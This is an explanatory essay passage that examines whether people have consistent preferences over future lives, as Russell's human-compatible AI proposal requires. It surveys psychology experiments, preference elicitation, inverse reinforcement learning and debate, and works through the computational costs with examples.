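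Russell is relaxed about ordinary inconsistency. In one example, a person prefers plain pizza to pineapple, sausage to plain, and pineapple to sausage, so whichever pizza a robot serves, the person would rather have another. But the person prefers any of the three to no pizza, and the robot can act on that. Russell says a robot can satisfy only the consistent part of someone's preferences. This is reasonable, but how useful such a robot is depends on how large the consistent part is, which the pizza example doesn't show.

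Some experiments come closer to testing how people rank futures. Russell describes one by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman in which people held a hand in cold water. One trial lasted 60 seconds at 14 degrees Celsius. The other began with the same 60 seconds and added 30 more at 15 degrees, which was still unpleasant but slightly less so. Participants did both trials, seven minutes apart and in either order, and then chose one to repeat. The great majority chose the longer trial, even though it included all the discomfort of the shorter one and more.

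Kahneman's explanation is that people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end, and largely neglect how long it lasted. The worst moment was the same in both trials, but the longer trial ended better.

Ed Diener, Derrick Wirtz and Shigehiro Oishi (2001) tested whether the same thing happens with whole lives in *End Effects of Rated Life Quality*. Participants read about Jen, an invented woman who had a very happy life and died suddenly and painlessly. In some versions she lived to 30 and in others to 60. Other versions added five years that were pleasant, but less so than before. Doubling the length of her life made almost no difference to how desirable participants rated it, but adding the five pleasant years lowered the ratings. When the life was miserable, adding five years that were still bad, but less so, raised them. Older people showed a similar pattern,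 and it persisted when the same participants rated a life with and without the extra years, one after the other.

These findings don't rule out a consistent ranking that puts the shorter life first, since someone may care about how a life is shaped and how it ends. Russell makes this defence himself. In his example, a person chooses between five days that each have a pleasure of 10 and five days with pleasures of 0, 0, 40, 0 and 0. The first total is higher, but no law of mathematics requires the person to prefer it. He adds that the memory of a single good day can sustain someone for years, so it may be reasonable for remembered experience to influence preferences.

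The defence is weaker if the answers depend on when someone asks. A person who rates Jen's shorter life higher would presumably still want five more pleasant years when they reach 60 themselves, which reverses their ranking of the same two lives. Russell accepts that preferences can change over time, but then "the person's ranking" is incomplete without a date.

### Watching two movies

Russell thinks it reasonable to suppose that adults have "roughly consistent preferences over future lives". In his thought experiment, a person watches two movies, each showing a future life they might lead in enough detail and breadth to amount to a virtual experience. They can then say which they prefer, or that they are indifferent. They don't need a list or a formula, and they don't have to predict anything.

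In an endnote, Russell says that nobody could run this test. It isn't meant as a procedure for machines either. According to Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, machines would learn to predict which life each person would prefer, while treating the predictions as uncertain and incomplete. A prediction would be right if it matched the life the person would choose after watching the movies, so that choice has to be definite even if nobody ever learns what it is.

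The obvious difficulty is that a full virtual experience of the next fifty years takes fifty years, and the person needs two of them to compare. Russell later suggests a compressed form, but if each movie lasts two hours, a day of the person's life gets about 0.4 seconds, which is too short to show a conversation or a meal. In a two-hour movie of the thirty-decision month, each day gets four minutes.

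Russell also points out that in many cases a clear preference would emerge long before the person had seen everything. This is plausible if one life is much worse than the other throughout, but less so if the two are close, since a marriage or an illness in the last third of the movie could change the person's preference. An early preference is reliable only if nothing in the unseen part could reverse it, and the person can't judge that without some idea of what the unseen part might contain.

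The viewer then has to remember the first movie while judging the second. Kahneman's participants had to remember only a minute or so of cold water, and the last half minute changed what most of them chose. A viewer with a similar memory would compare the high points and endings of two lives and overlook how long the good and bad stretches lasted. Perhaps high points and endings are what the viewer cares about. But the viewer would be judging the movies rather than the futures if an editor could change the answer by cutting the same life differently.

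Watching the movies might also change the viewer's preferences. Russell writes that there is an answer "based on who you are now", as there is to whether someone will like durian before they try it. Elsewhere in the book he writes that preferences are "modified all the time, by every experience a person has", and a movie here amounts to a virtual experience of half a century. He distinguishes preference update, where people learn more about what they already want, from preference change, where they come to want something else. The test requires that the movies cause only preference update. A bite of durian probably does only that, but experiencing fifty years as a monk might also change what the viewer wants.

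Someone also has to decide how much detail is enough. *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a forum summary of the last third of Russell's book, objects that possible lives are too many and too varied for anyone to conceive of them fully. Even an enormously powerful computer would have to leave things out, and it is unclear where the abstraction should start. Although the number of lives doesn't matter for a test that compares only two at a time, the need for abstraction is a serious problem. An editor can't decide what to leave out without knowing what matters to the viewer, which is what the test is supposed to reveal.

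Savage faced a similar problem. He could not formulate criteria for choosing a small world that captures a real decision well enough, and thought the choice might remain a matter of judgment and experience.

Russell's use of "breadth" leaves open a similar choice about whether the movie shows only what the person would experience. He says people have preferences about their grandchildren and about strangers, living now or in the future. A movie of one's own life ends before most of what happens to the grandchildren, and it leaves out what the person would never discover, such as a friend's betrayal. If the movie shows these things, it is no longer a virtual experience of that life, and the viewer judges it with knowledge the person living it would not have.

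Suppose the person does give clear answers about a handful of pairs. How much that supports a claim about all pairs depends on how demanding the check is. One check is to look for cycles like the one with the pizzas. A person who compares three futures by tossing a coin for each pair avoids a cycle three times out of four, so passing this check once or twice means little. Passing it for ten separate sets of three is better evidence, since someone tossing coins would do so less than 6 percent of the time.

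Another check is to repeat the same pairs on a different day. If a person gives the same answer both times for 300 randomly chosen pairs, we can be 95 percent confident that they would do so for about 99 percent of all pairs. The thirty-decision month has about 5.8 × 10¹⁷ pairs, so about 5.8 × 10¹⁵ could still be exceptions. Two randomly chosen months differ in about fifteen decisions, but an assistant deciding whether to accept a dinner invitation may have to compare months that differ in only one or two. The exceptions are probably most common among these pairs, because they are the closest.

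Russell claims only that people's preferences are "roughly consistent", which is easier to defend against this kind of scrutiny than a claim that they are consistent. But his definition, like the theorem behind it, requires them to be consistent.

The movies also leave out the lotteries. If the assistant accepts an invitation while ten other answers are still open, the person faces 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible months, each with some probability. Watching a two-hour movie of each would take 85 days, and the person would then have to weigh the movies by their probabilities. People had trouble treating even Lichtenstein and Slovic's bets consistently, though each bet had only two outcomes.

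### Recognising a catastrophe

Russell suspects the movie claim is stronger than he needs. If the aim is only to keep very capable machines from being catastrophic for humanity, he says, it is enough that adults can recognise a catastrophic future when someone describes it in great detail.

This fallback replaces the ranking with two categories. Each future needs one bit, so a table for the thirty-decision month takes 2³⁰ bits, or 134 megabytes, instead of the 3.8 gigabytes of a full ranking. For 300 decisions, the table would still need about 2 × 10⁹⁰ bits, twice Lloyd's estimate of what the matter in the universe can hold. So people can't have sorted the futures one by one, and the fallback, like the full ranking, needs a rule that applies to futures nobody has ever seen.

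Some such rules are very simple. Russell mentions human extinction in the near future, and people being turned into battery farms as in *The Matrix*. Hardly anyone would need to watch a future play out to reject it if everybody dies next year. A one-sentence rule is enough to reject every future with that feature, whatever else it contains. People don't have to weigh the feature against others, because nothing else in the future could make up for it.

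Simon had proposed much the same simplification for ordinary choices. His simplest pay-off function has only two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, and a person searches for an action whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. His chess example shows a difficulty with this method. Every position is objectively won, lost or drawn, but a player sees some as clearly won, some as clearly lost, and a great many as neither. The method works well if a large enough share of cases are clear.

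It can also be unclear whether a future is catastrophic. If people gradually handed over every important decision to machines and were content throughout, one viewer might consider that a disaster and another might welcome it. Russell says that no sensible person today would want to adopt the preferences of ancient Rome, with its slavery and gladiators, and that later generations may find some present attitudes repulsive. A Roman asked to identify the catastrophic futures might have missed many that people now would reject. A more detailed description of those futures would not have helped, because the Roman would not have objected to the slavery in them.

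A two-category ranking also gives poor guidance once catastrophe is unlikely. If every acceptable future has a utility of 1 and every catastrophic one a utility of 0, the expected utility of an action is the probability of avoiding catastrophe. An assistant with this objective would be indifferent between a wonderful month and an equally safe but dreary one, and would cancel every dinner in the month to lower the risk by one in a billion. Russell doesn't propose this as a complete objective. He says that human preferences have much finer structure. A machine would presumably have to learn some of that structure, and the doubts about the full ranking would apply to whatever part it used.

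The fallback is the best supported of Russell's claims because it relies only on judgments that people plainly can make in the clearest cases. It justifies building machines that avoid those cases, but it does not show that people have an objective as he defines it.

### Preferences built from values and reasons

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the assumption that preferences are the basic facts about what people want. In their view, people construct preferences from values and reasons for acting. A person comparing the two months thinks that skipping the brother's birthday would be unkind, that another late night would be reckless, and that seeing an old friend would be good for them. They form a preference from these judgments rather than by consulting a number attached to each month. "Unkind" and "reckless" are what philosophers call thick concepts, which describe an action and evaluate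 it at the same time.

Unlike a stored ranking, this view explains how people can judge futures they have never imagined. A reason such as "that would be unkind" applies to new situations too. This view also explains preference reversals, again unlike a stored ranking. A different question can bring different reasons to mind, so the same person can give a different answer without lying or miscalculating.

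The thinking may not always end in one answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that some values may be incommensurable, meaning the person has no rate at which to trade one for the other. They suggest replacing the single utility number with a list of numbers (one for each value), intervals, or conditional preference networks (CP-nets), all of which can leave some pairs of futures unranked.

The drawback is that many pairs may end up unranked. Suppose one future counts as better only if it scores higher on every value. If the scores for different values are independent and there are no ties, two randomly chosen futures can be compared half of the time with two values, one time in eight with the four that Simon mentions for jobs, and about one time in 500 with ten. Real values are not independent, since a better-paid job often has more prestige too, and people are usually willing to give up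 some of one value for more of another. How many pairs remain unranked depends on how many of these trades they will make, which can't be worked out by counting futures.

Russell's viewer may also say that they are indifferent, but being indifferent between two futures is different from being unable to compare them. Someone who is indifferent between two jobs should prefer the first as soon as its salary rises by ten dollars. A person torn between becoming a nurse and becoming a violinist would probably be just as torn if nursing paid ten dollars more. If so, a single utility number for each career can't represent their attitude, and watching the rest of both movies may not change that.

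The case against preferences as the foundation is still undeveloped in places. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call their own arguments relatively brief and say that they are not trying to settle any particular thesis. Appealing to values and reasons also does not remove the computational limits, since a person still has to notice which reasons apply to a future and weigh them with the same slow brain. But the proposal does change what it would take for a person to have an objective. Under it, a gap in the ranking, which is a defect on Russell's definition, may be an accurate description of someone whose values do not settle the matter.

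They also conclude that a general-purpose assistant should follow the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate, rather than simply maximise the satisfaction of one person's preferences. If the person is torn between the dinner and an early night, the assistant could explain what they would give up with each and leave the choice open. It could do this without knowing which month ranks higher, as long as it knew which choices it should make itself and which it should leave to the person.

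## Asking people about futures too long to inspect

Suppose a person has a consistent ranking of the thirty-decision months and answers every question about it truthfully. An assistant could try to learn the ranking by showing the person two months at a time and asking which is better. This may still fail, either because there are too many questions to ask or because each one takes too long to answer.

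### How many comparisons a ranking takes

Identifying one ranking of the 2³⁰ months takes about 3.1 × 10¹⁰ bits, so the assistant needs at least that many answers. Standard sorting methods need only slightly more. At one answer per second, the minimum would take about 970 years.

That figure applies when every ranking is possible. Jamieson and Nowak calculated how much smaller it is when the ranking has a simple geometric structure (*Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, 2011). They treat each of n objects as a point in a space with d dimensions, one for each feature that matters. The person's ideal is also a point in this space, and the person prefers whichever of two objects is closer to it.

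The additive rule for the month has this structure. Each month can be written as thirty coordinates, 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the ideal's coordinate for dinner on the 2nd is r, accepting adds (1 − r)² to the squared distance from the ideal, and declining adds r². Declining therefore adds 2r − 1 more than accepting, whatever the other 29 answers are. This difference is the dinner's weight, up to a choice of unit, so thirty weights give a space with thirty dimensions.

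With this structure, the number of possible rankings grows roughly like n²ᵈ, which is far smaller than n!. The number of questions falls to the order of d × log₂n, which for the month is 30 × 30 = 900, or fifteen minutes at one answer per second. The true number is somewhat higher because this estimate leaves out constants. For a billion points with no special alignments, counting the possible rankings gives a minimum of about 1,660 questions. The months do have special alignments, since they are the corners of a cube, so 900 is only a guide to the scale. In Jamieson and Nowak's simulations with 100 objects, their method never needed more than twice the minimum number of questions.

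The method ranks the objects one at a time and asks only about comparisons that earlier answers leave open. Each answer shows which side of the boundary halfway between two objects the ideal lies on. Once the program has ranked k objects, the answers confine the ideal to a small region, and the boundary between a new object and an old one crosses this region with a probability proportional to 1/k². The new object has k such boundaries, so it requires about 1/k questions on average, up to a constant factor. The total for n objects is therefore roughly proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which grows only as fast as the logarithm of n. Jamieson and Nowak compare this to an eye test, in which a doctor searches millions of possible prescriptions with a handful of "better or worse?" questions.

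The saving disappears if the program picks its questions at random. Most random questions have answers that the program could have worked out itself, and it can easily miss the few that would settle the ranking. For a billion points in thirty dimensions, the program must ask about some 98 percent of all pairs to have even a 50 percent chance of determining the ranking. At one question per second, that takes about 18 billion years.

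### What the saving depends on

The program has to know where every object lies in the space before it asks anything. For the months, someone must already have chosen the thirty answers as the features that matter and assumed that they don't interact. If every pair of decisions can interact, the space has 465 dimensions and the estimate rises from 900 questions to about 14,000. If every group of decisions can interact, all N! rankings are possible again and the program no longer reduces the number of questions.

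The result also averages over all the rankings that the geometry allows, treating each as equally likely. In two or more dimensions, some arrangements of the objects can require at least n − 1 questions, which for the month would take 34 years. Jamieson and Nowak regard such arrangements as atypical. This seems reasonable for lenses and sounds, but nobody can tell from the geometry alone whether it is true of futures.

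The computation can be infeasible even when a person could answer all the questions. With 300 decisions, the person would answer about 300 × 300 = 90,000 questions, which would take 25 hours. But the method goes through the futures one by one, and no computer can go through 2 × 10⁹⁰ of them. An assistant would have to learn the weights without producing the ranked list.

All of this assumes that people answer consistently, which they often don't. If their mistakes are independent, the program can repeat each question and take the majority answer. Suppose a person answers wrongly 20 percent of the time. Jamieson and Nowak's bound then guarantees the correct ranking of a billion objects with 95 percent probability if the program asks each question 155 times. That raises the number of answers from 900 to about 140,000, which still take less than two days to collect.

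But the assumption that mistakes are independent fits a crowd better than one person. Someone who misjudges a pair of months will probably make the same mistake the next time. Repeating the question then doesn't help, and no method can reliably tell apart two rankings that differ only in the order of that pair. Jamieson and Nowak suggest asking indirectly. To compare A with B, the program asks the person to compare each of them with many other objects that may rank between them, then takes a vote. This usually recovers an approximate ranking, but it helps little when hardly anything ranks between A and B.

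Jamieson and Nowak tried this on 100 audio signals, using people's judgments of how similar the signals were. The task was to rank the signals by their similarity to a given one. With the signals placed in two dimensions, the program used 14.5 percent of the comparisons on average, and its rankings differed from people's judgments on 31 percent of pairs. But the two-dimensional placement, which the researchers had derived from all the judgments, already differed from those judgments on 23 percent of pairs. So most of the mismatch came from forcing the judgments into two dimensions or from inconsistency in the judgments, and asking more questions would have removed only a small part of it.

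### Judging a fragment of a future

Comparing two sounds takes seconds. If the person instead compares two possible months in each of the 900 questions, and watches each month as a two-hour movie, answering them all takes 3,600 hours, or 150 days without sleep, to plan a single month. The assistant therefore has to show less of each future, and the person has to guess the rest.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, study what such a person's answers mean. They start from the observation that an infinite trajectory contains too much data for a human to process, so researchers can only ask about finite pieces. In their model, a person scores a fragment that starts in state s₀ and ends in state s_T as

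r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_T₋₁, a_T₋₁) + V(s_T).

The r terms are the rewards within the fragment, and V(s_T) is the person's estimate of the value of everything that follows it. The person chooses one fragment over another with probability σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is the first fragment's score minus the second's. Equal scores give a 50 percent chance, and a lead of 2 gives 88 percent.

The answers therefore mix what people want with what they believe. Suppose an employee compares three evenings of working late with three evenings at home. Each late evening has a reward of −1 and each evening at home has a reward of 0, but the employee believes that working late will lead to a promotion worth 5. The late evenings score −3 + 5 = 2 and the evenings at home score 0, so the employee chooses the late evenings 88 percent of the time. If the assistant assumes that people only add up the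 rewards they see, it infers that three late evenings are worth 2 and schedules late evenings all month. If no promotion was ever on offer, the assistant has mistaken the employee's false belief for a preference for working late.

Better knowledge of the world does not necessarily help the assistant. In an example from Marklund and Van Roy, a person wants a robot on a grid to reach a treasure quickly, and wrongly believes that a robot that leaves the grid on the left reappears on the right. The person therefore prefers a fragment in which the robot moves to the left edge. An assistant that knows the grid doesn't wrap around, and assumes that the person knows this too, can explain this preference only by inferring a large reward at the left edge. It then sends the robot there instead of to the treasure.

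In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained programs with people's choices between short clips of behaviour. Their work popularised the simpler assumption that the chance of someone choosing a clip depends only on the sum of the rewards within it. Marklund and Van Roy note that the rewards learned in those experiments also reflected rewards still to come, which suggests that people were judging what each clip would lead to.

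Developers now train language models largely on judgments of single responses. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) lists the usual forms as pairwise preferences, ratings and safety flags. If the response is a poem, it may be most of what matters, but if it is mortgage advice, nearly everything that matters happens after the person has finished reading, so the judgment consists almost entirely of V.

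To fix this, Marklund and Van Roy estimate r and V separately and keep only r as the person's goal. They tested this with two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 5-by-5 grid. One knew how the grid worked and the other wrongly thought it wrapped around, so the two often made different choices. The method recovered nearly the same rewards from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons of three-state fragments to reduce the typical error to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1.

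That is 600 comparisons for each of the grid's 25 squares, and the simulated people chose exactly as the program assumed. Learning was slower when differences in V were larger, because the choices then depended less on r. It was faster when both fragments ended in the same state, because V is then the same for both and cancels out. An assistant could use this by asking someone to compare two ways of spending a week that leave them equally rested, equally rich and equally likely to get the promotion. But it wouldn't learn directly from the answers how much the person values rest, money or promotion later on.

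The theorem behind the method also assumes that a reward function can express the person's preferences over complete futures. This rules out a preference for an equal split between two cities, for example, unless the state records the past. A further assumption is that the person expects the world to spend the same share of its time in each state in the long run, whichever fragment comes first. That assumption suits a game in which the robot can always try again, but it suits marriage, emigration or a fatal accident much less well, because people care about these partly for their lasting effects.

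### Proposals that are hard to evaluate

An assistant can avoid showing two futures in full by proposing a change to a plan the person already has. Even then, a large change takes more effort to check than a small one. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, build this effort into a model they call ProSE. A user accepts a proposal with probability

σ(κ[ΔV − ρg(d)]).

ΔV is how much the proposal improves things by the user's own values, and d is its distance from the present state. The function g converts distance into effort, ρ sets how much that effort counts against the proposal, and κ sets how decisively the user responds to the difference.

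In their illustration, κ is 1, ρ is 0.5, g(d) is d², and a proposal at distance d brings a gain of d. These settings would fit an assistant that suggests changing d answers in a draft of the month, each change being worth 1:

| Answers changed | Gain | Penalty | Chance of acceptance | Information about ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 50% | 4.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 18% | 12.1 |
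| 4 | 4 | 8 | 2% | 4.5 |

If the best month differs from the draft in all thirty answers, proposing it brings a gain of 30 and a penalty of 450. The user will almost never accept it, even though it is best by their own values. An assistant that assumed every rejection reflected the user's ranking would conclude that this month is worse than the draft.

To interpret rejections, the assistant has to learn ρ, and it learns most from proposals the user will probably reject. Suppose it wants to know whether ρ is 0.4 or 0.6. The user has a 65 percent chance of accepting a proposal to change one answer if ρ is 0.4, and a 60 percent chance if ρ is 0.6, so the response reveals little. With three changes, the chances are 35 and 8 percent. The last column of the table gives the Fisher information, a standard measure of how much a response reveals about ρ. It peaks near a distance of 3.03, where the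 user accepts about 17 percent of the time. Zhu and colleagues prove that the peak always falls where rejection is more likely than acceptance, provided the penalty eventually outgrows the gain and a few technical conditions hold.

They then tested a planner that looks two proposals ahead and accounts for how each possible response would change its beliefs. In one simulated task, a corridor leads to four branches, and the user secretly prefers the end of one. The assistant has five proposals to get the user there. When distant proposals were hard to evaluate, the planner succeeded in 51.5 percent of 200 runs. A planner that also learned about the individual user, but looked only one step ahead, succeeded in 21.5 percent. A planner that always proposed the state with the highest value never succeeded. A planner that was given the user's preferences and limits from the start succeeded in 99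 percent.

A smaller task with only two proposals tested where the planner's advantage comes from. The planner succeeded in 81.5 percent of runs, against 55.5 percent for a version that also looked two steps ahead but ignored what it would learn from the first response. The full planner always began with a proposal that had little value in itself but revealed which goal the user preferred.

The advantage disappeared when proposals were easy to evaluate. The simulated users followed the acceptance formula exactly, so the experiments show what an assistant should do if the formula is right, but don't test whether people behave this way. Zhu and colleagues expect the right measure of distance to depend on the task. In the month example, changing five dinner times may take less thought than changing one decision about lending the car. Their planner also examines every pair of successive proposals.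 If any of the 2³⁰ months can be a proposal, there are about 10¹⁸ pairs, so a practical assistant would need a shortlist.

### Checking a long comparison piece by piece

People who can't take in a whole future may still be able to check a small part of an argument about it. One approach, decomposition, divides a question into smaller ones and combines the answers. A fifty-year life has about 18,000 days. If its utility is the sum of daily rewards, many helpers could judge a few days each and a program could add up the results. Together, the helpers would still have to watch the whole life.

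Debate requires much less watching. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a contest in which two machines defend opposite answers and a human judge picks the winner. Suppose one machine claims that the daily rewards in a life add up to 9,000, and the other disputes this. The first machine must then give a total for each half of the life, with the two adding up to 9,000. If the original claim is false, at least one of these totals is false too, and the opponent challenges it. After at most fifteen such splits, the machines disagree about a single day, and the judge only has to assess that day.

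Debate can also settle comparisons in a CP-net, where proving that one month is better than another may take an extremely long chain of improving flips. In the thirty-decision month, a chain that never repeats a month has fewer than 2³⁰ flips. A machine that claims there is such a chain from month B to month A has to name the month at its midpoint. If the claim is false, there is no chain across at least one of the two halves, and the opponent challenges that half. After thirty rounds, a single flip is left, such as cancelling the taxi on an evening at home, and the person only has to say whether it is an improvement.

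These comparisons are PSPACE-complete for CP-nets in general, so the example shows how much debate can do in theory. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) recounts that a judge limited to polynomial time can use debate to settle any problem in PSPACE and, with cross-examination, any problem in NEXP. But the machines have to find the right midpoints and the false halves, which may itself be intractable. Later versions of the theory therefore account for how much computation the honest debater needs.

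The theory also assumes a correct and unbiased judge. If the judge is wrong about one day in a hundred, checking days at random would go wrong 1 percent of the time. But a dishonest debater that knows the judge's weaknesses can confine its false claims to the roughly 180 days the judge gets wrong, and survive every challenge. Splitting a life into days makes each judgment easier but gives the debater many more judgments to exploit.

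Some preferences about a life also don't split into preferences about days. The readers who rated Jen's life lower when it included five additional pleasant years did not judge it by adding up its days. A debate about daily totals could correctly establish that the longer life has the higher total and still give an answer these readers reject. If the man who wants to divide his life between Lisbon and Oslo has a running count of his years in each city, a judge can check that count one step at a time. For preferences about the shape or ending of a life, someone first has to find a summary that can be checked in a similar way.

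### How much communication agreement requires

Every method so far relies on a particular kind of question, whereas Nayebi's 2025 and 2026 papers study how much people and machines must communicate to agree, whatever messages they exchange. There are M tasks, each with D possible states of the world and a function that scores each state from 0 to 1. N agents, human or machine, start with different beliefs about which state they are in. They exchange messages until, on every task, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε, with a small probability of failure allowed.

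Nayebi proves that for some tasks and some initial beliefs, the number of bits any protocol needs grows at least in proportion to M × N² × log(1/ε), even if the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. Ignoring a constant factor, the bound for one person, one machine and an ε of 0.01 is about 27 bits per task, which comes to about 800 bits for thirty tasks and 2.9 × 10¹⁰ bits for 2³⁰ tasks. The thirty tasks could be the weights of the thirty decisions, while the 2³⁰ tasks would treat the value of each month separately.

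The bound alone does not establish Nayebi's conclusion that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable and that people have to agree on a short list of objectives. It grows in direct proportion to M, the number of separate tasks, so it becomes exponential only if M does. It is also a worst-case result, for tasks chosen so that agreeing on some does not make it easy to agree on the rest. If a person dislikes late nights for the same reason in every month, learning this once helps settle a billion comparisons. The bound measures how much work agreement would take if the tasks had no such shared structure.

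The number of states D does not appear in this bound, but it does appear in a stronger one, which grows in proportion to M × N² × (Dν + log(1/ε)), where ν measures how far apart the agents' initial beliefs are. With two agents and a single task whose states are the 2³⁰ months, the term containing D is about 4.3 × 10⁹ × ν. The stronger bound applies only to protocols where each bit changes the relative likelihood of any two states by at most a constant factor and the agents first construct a shared prior by a particular procedure.

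The term with D comes from building that shared prior. As Nayebi points out, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had already shown that if agents start with a common prior, the number of messages they need does not depend on the number of states. The basic assistance game avoids this work by assuming a common prior. In practice, the prior has to come from somewhere, and if the machine's prior differs from the person's, the guarantee no longer applies.

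Nayebi also warns about rare states when agents have limited computing power and learn from samples. Suppose one month in a million contains a catastrophe. If the assistant asks 900 questions about randomly chosen pairs of months, the person sees 1,800 months, and the chance that any of them contains a catastrophe is about 0.2 percent. Nayebi recommends concentrating human oversight on the cases that matter most for safety. The assistant would therefore ask some questions because the futures in them might be disastrous, even if other questions would reveal more about the rest of the ranking.

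## Inferring a ranking from what people do

An assistant can also learn about a person without asking anything. A person who makes the month's thirty decisions leaves a record of thirty choices without spending any extra time. Under Russell's third principle, such behaviour is the machine's ultimate source of information about preferences. But the record shows only what the person did, so to infer what the person wants, the machine has to assume something about how people choose, and applying that assumption can take a great deal of computation.

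### From a choice to a belief

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do this with Bayes' rule. The machine begins with a prior over reward functions, which can reflect general knowledge about the task. In a treasure hunt, for example, most places probably have a reward near zero and a few have a large one.

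Next, the machine needs a model of choice. Ramachandran and Amir use the Boltzmann model, in which the probability that the person takes action a in situation s is

P(a | s) = exp(αQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(αQ(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all the available actions a′. Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect from taking action a and then making the best possible choices afterwards. The number α measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If α is 0, they choose at random, and as it grows, they come closer to never making a mistake.

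Suppose a friend invites the person to dinner on the 2nd. Someone who wants company values the evening at 3 and the next day's tiredness at −1, so accepting has a Q of 2. Someone who wants rest values them at 1 and −3, so accepting has a Q of −2. Declining has a Q of 0 for both. With an α of 1, the person who wants company accepts with a probability of e²/(e² + 1), or 88 percent, and the person who wants rest accepts with a probability of 12 percent.

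If the assistant initially gives "wants company" a probability of 20 percent, the first acceptance raises it to (0.2 × 0.88) / (0.2 × 0.88 + 0.8 × 0.12), or about 65 percent. This figure depends heavily on α. The same acceptance would raise the probability to only 40 percent with an α of 0.5, but to 99 percent with an α of 3.

To calculate the probability of a whole month of choices, the machine multiplies the probabilities of the individual choices. This assumes that the person follows one fixed policy and isn't experimenting. If someone ordered durian to find out whether they like it, the machine would wrongly take the order as evidence that they do.

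### A planning problem for every candidate

Most of the computation goes into the Q values. To calculate Q for the dinner, the machine has to work out the best way to spend the rest of the month, because how much tiredness on the 3rd matters depends on what the person will do that day and afterwards. It has to do this again for every candidate reward function, since the best month is different for someone who wants rest than for someone who wants company. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the computation needed to test a candidate in this way usually scales poorly.

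Each candidate reward function requires its own plan. If each of the thirty weights in an additive rule can take ten values, there are 10³⁰ candidates, and no computer can plan for all of them. Ramachandran and Amir therefore draw a sample. Their program starts with one reward function, proposes a small change and compares the probabilities of the old and new functions. It always moves to the new function if that is more probable, and sometimes moves even if it is less probable. In the long run, it visits each reward function in proportion to its probability given the behaviour. The program also reuses its last plan, since a small change in the rewards usually changes the best plan little or not at all.

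Ramachandran and Amir prove that, if all reward functions are equally likely at the start, then apart from a factor for accuracy, the number of steps needs to grow only in proportion to N², where N is the number of states. How encouraging this is depends on what a state contains. If it contains the day and two yes-or-no facts, such as whether the person is tired and has booked a flight, the month has 120 states and N² is 14,400. If it contains every previous answer, N is about a billion and N² is about 10¹⁸.

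The proof also assumes that the largest possible reward shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Ramachandran and Amir consider this harmless because the machine can rescale the rewards afterwards. But behaviour in the Boltzmann model depends on α multiplied by Q, so if α is fixed, shrinking the rewards makes the modelled person choose more and more randomly as N grows. If α grows to compensate, the bound in the proof becomes exponential. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover someone who chooses fairly reliably in a large world.

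Sometimes the machine can avoid most of the planning by working backwards. Suppose it guesses that accepting the dinner leads to a total of 12 and that the best continuation afterwards is worth 10. Without discounting, the dinner itself must be worth 2. Getting from Q values to rewards takes little more than a subtraction, whereas getting from rewards to Q values means solving a planning problem. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this asymmetry in a method called ValueWalk, which samples Q values and calculates the rewards from them. They compared it to Ramachandran and Amir's program, PolicyWalk, on grids of three sizes:

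| States | Seconds per effective sample, PolicyWalk | Seconds per effective sample, ValueWalk |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.86 | 0.20 |
| 36 | 9.00 | 0.71 |
| 144 | 246.43 | 0.77 |

With 144 states, PolicyWalk takes almost three days to produce a thousand effective samples, while ValueWalk takes 13 minutes. Part of the speedup comes from a better way of proposing changes. When Bajgar and colleagues added it to PolicyWalk, the time fell to 18 seconds per sample.

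ValueWalk is still slow on larger problems. On three simulated control tasks, such as landing a spacecraft, it trained for between 2 and 19 hours, while a rival method called AVRIL needed one to five minutes. AVRIL saves time by keeping a single estimate of the Q values. On the smallest grid, this made it far too confident, and it assigned extremely low probability to the true rewards of both the goal and the obstacle. Such overconfidence is a problem for an assistant that is supposed to stay uncertain about what people want.

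Another version of the Boltzmann model gives each complete future a probability equal to exp(αU), where U is that future's utility, divided by the sum of exp(αU) over all possible futures. Even for the thirty-decision month, that sum has over a billion terms.

With additive weights, however, the sum factors, so nobody has to add these terms one by one. If α is 1 and two decisions have weights of 3 and 2, the sum is 1 + e³ + e² + e⁵, which equals (1 + e³)(1 + e²). Likewise, the sum for the month is a product of thirty factors. If each decision interacts only with the one before it, a running calculation needs about 120 terms. The number of futures makes the sum infeasible only when the interactions are too complex for such shortcuts.

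### Networks of hidden causes

An assistant might explain the month's choices by a few hidden traits, such as liking company, needing rest or worrying about money. A Bayesian network represents this as a diagram with an arrow from each trait to every decision it influences, together with the probability of each decision given those traits. The assistant then has to estimate from the decisions how likely it is that the person needs rest. With thirty yes-or-no traits, the most direct method adds up the probabilities of 2³⁰ combinations.

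Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating such probabilities exactly is NP-hard for networks in general, and Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating them is NP-hard too. According to the textbook chapter *Reasoning with Uncertainty*, approximation remains NP-hard even if the allowed error is any fixed amount below 0.5. Answering 0.5 to every question is useless but never wrong by more than 0.5, and no known tractable method can guarantee to do better on every network.

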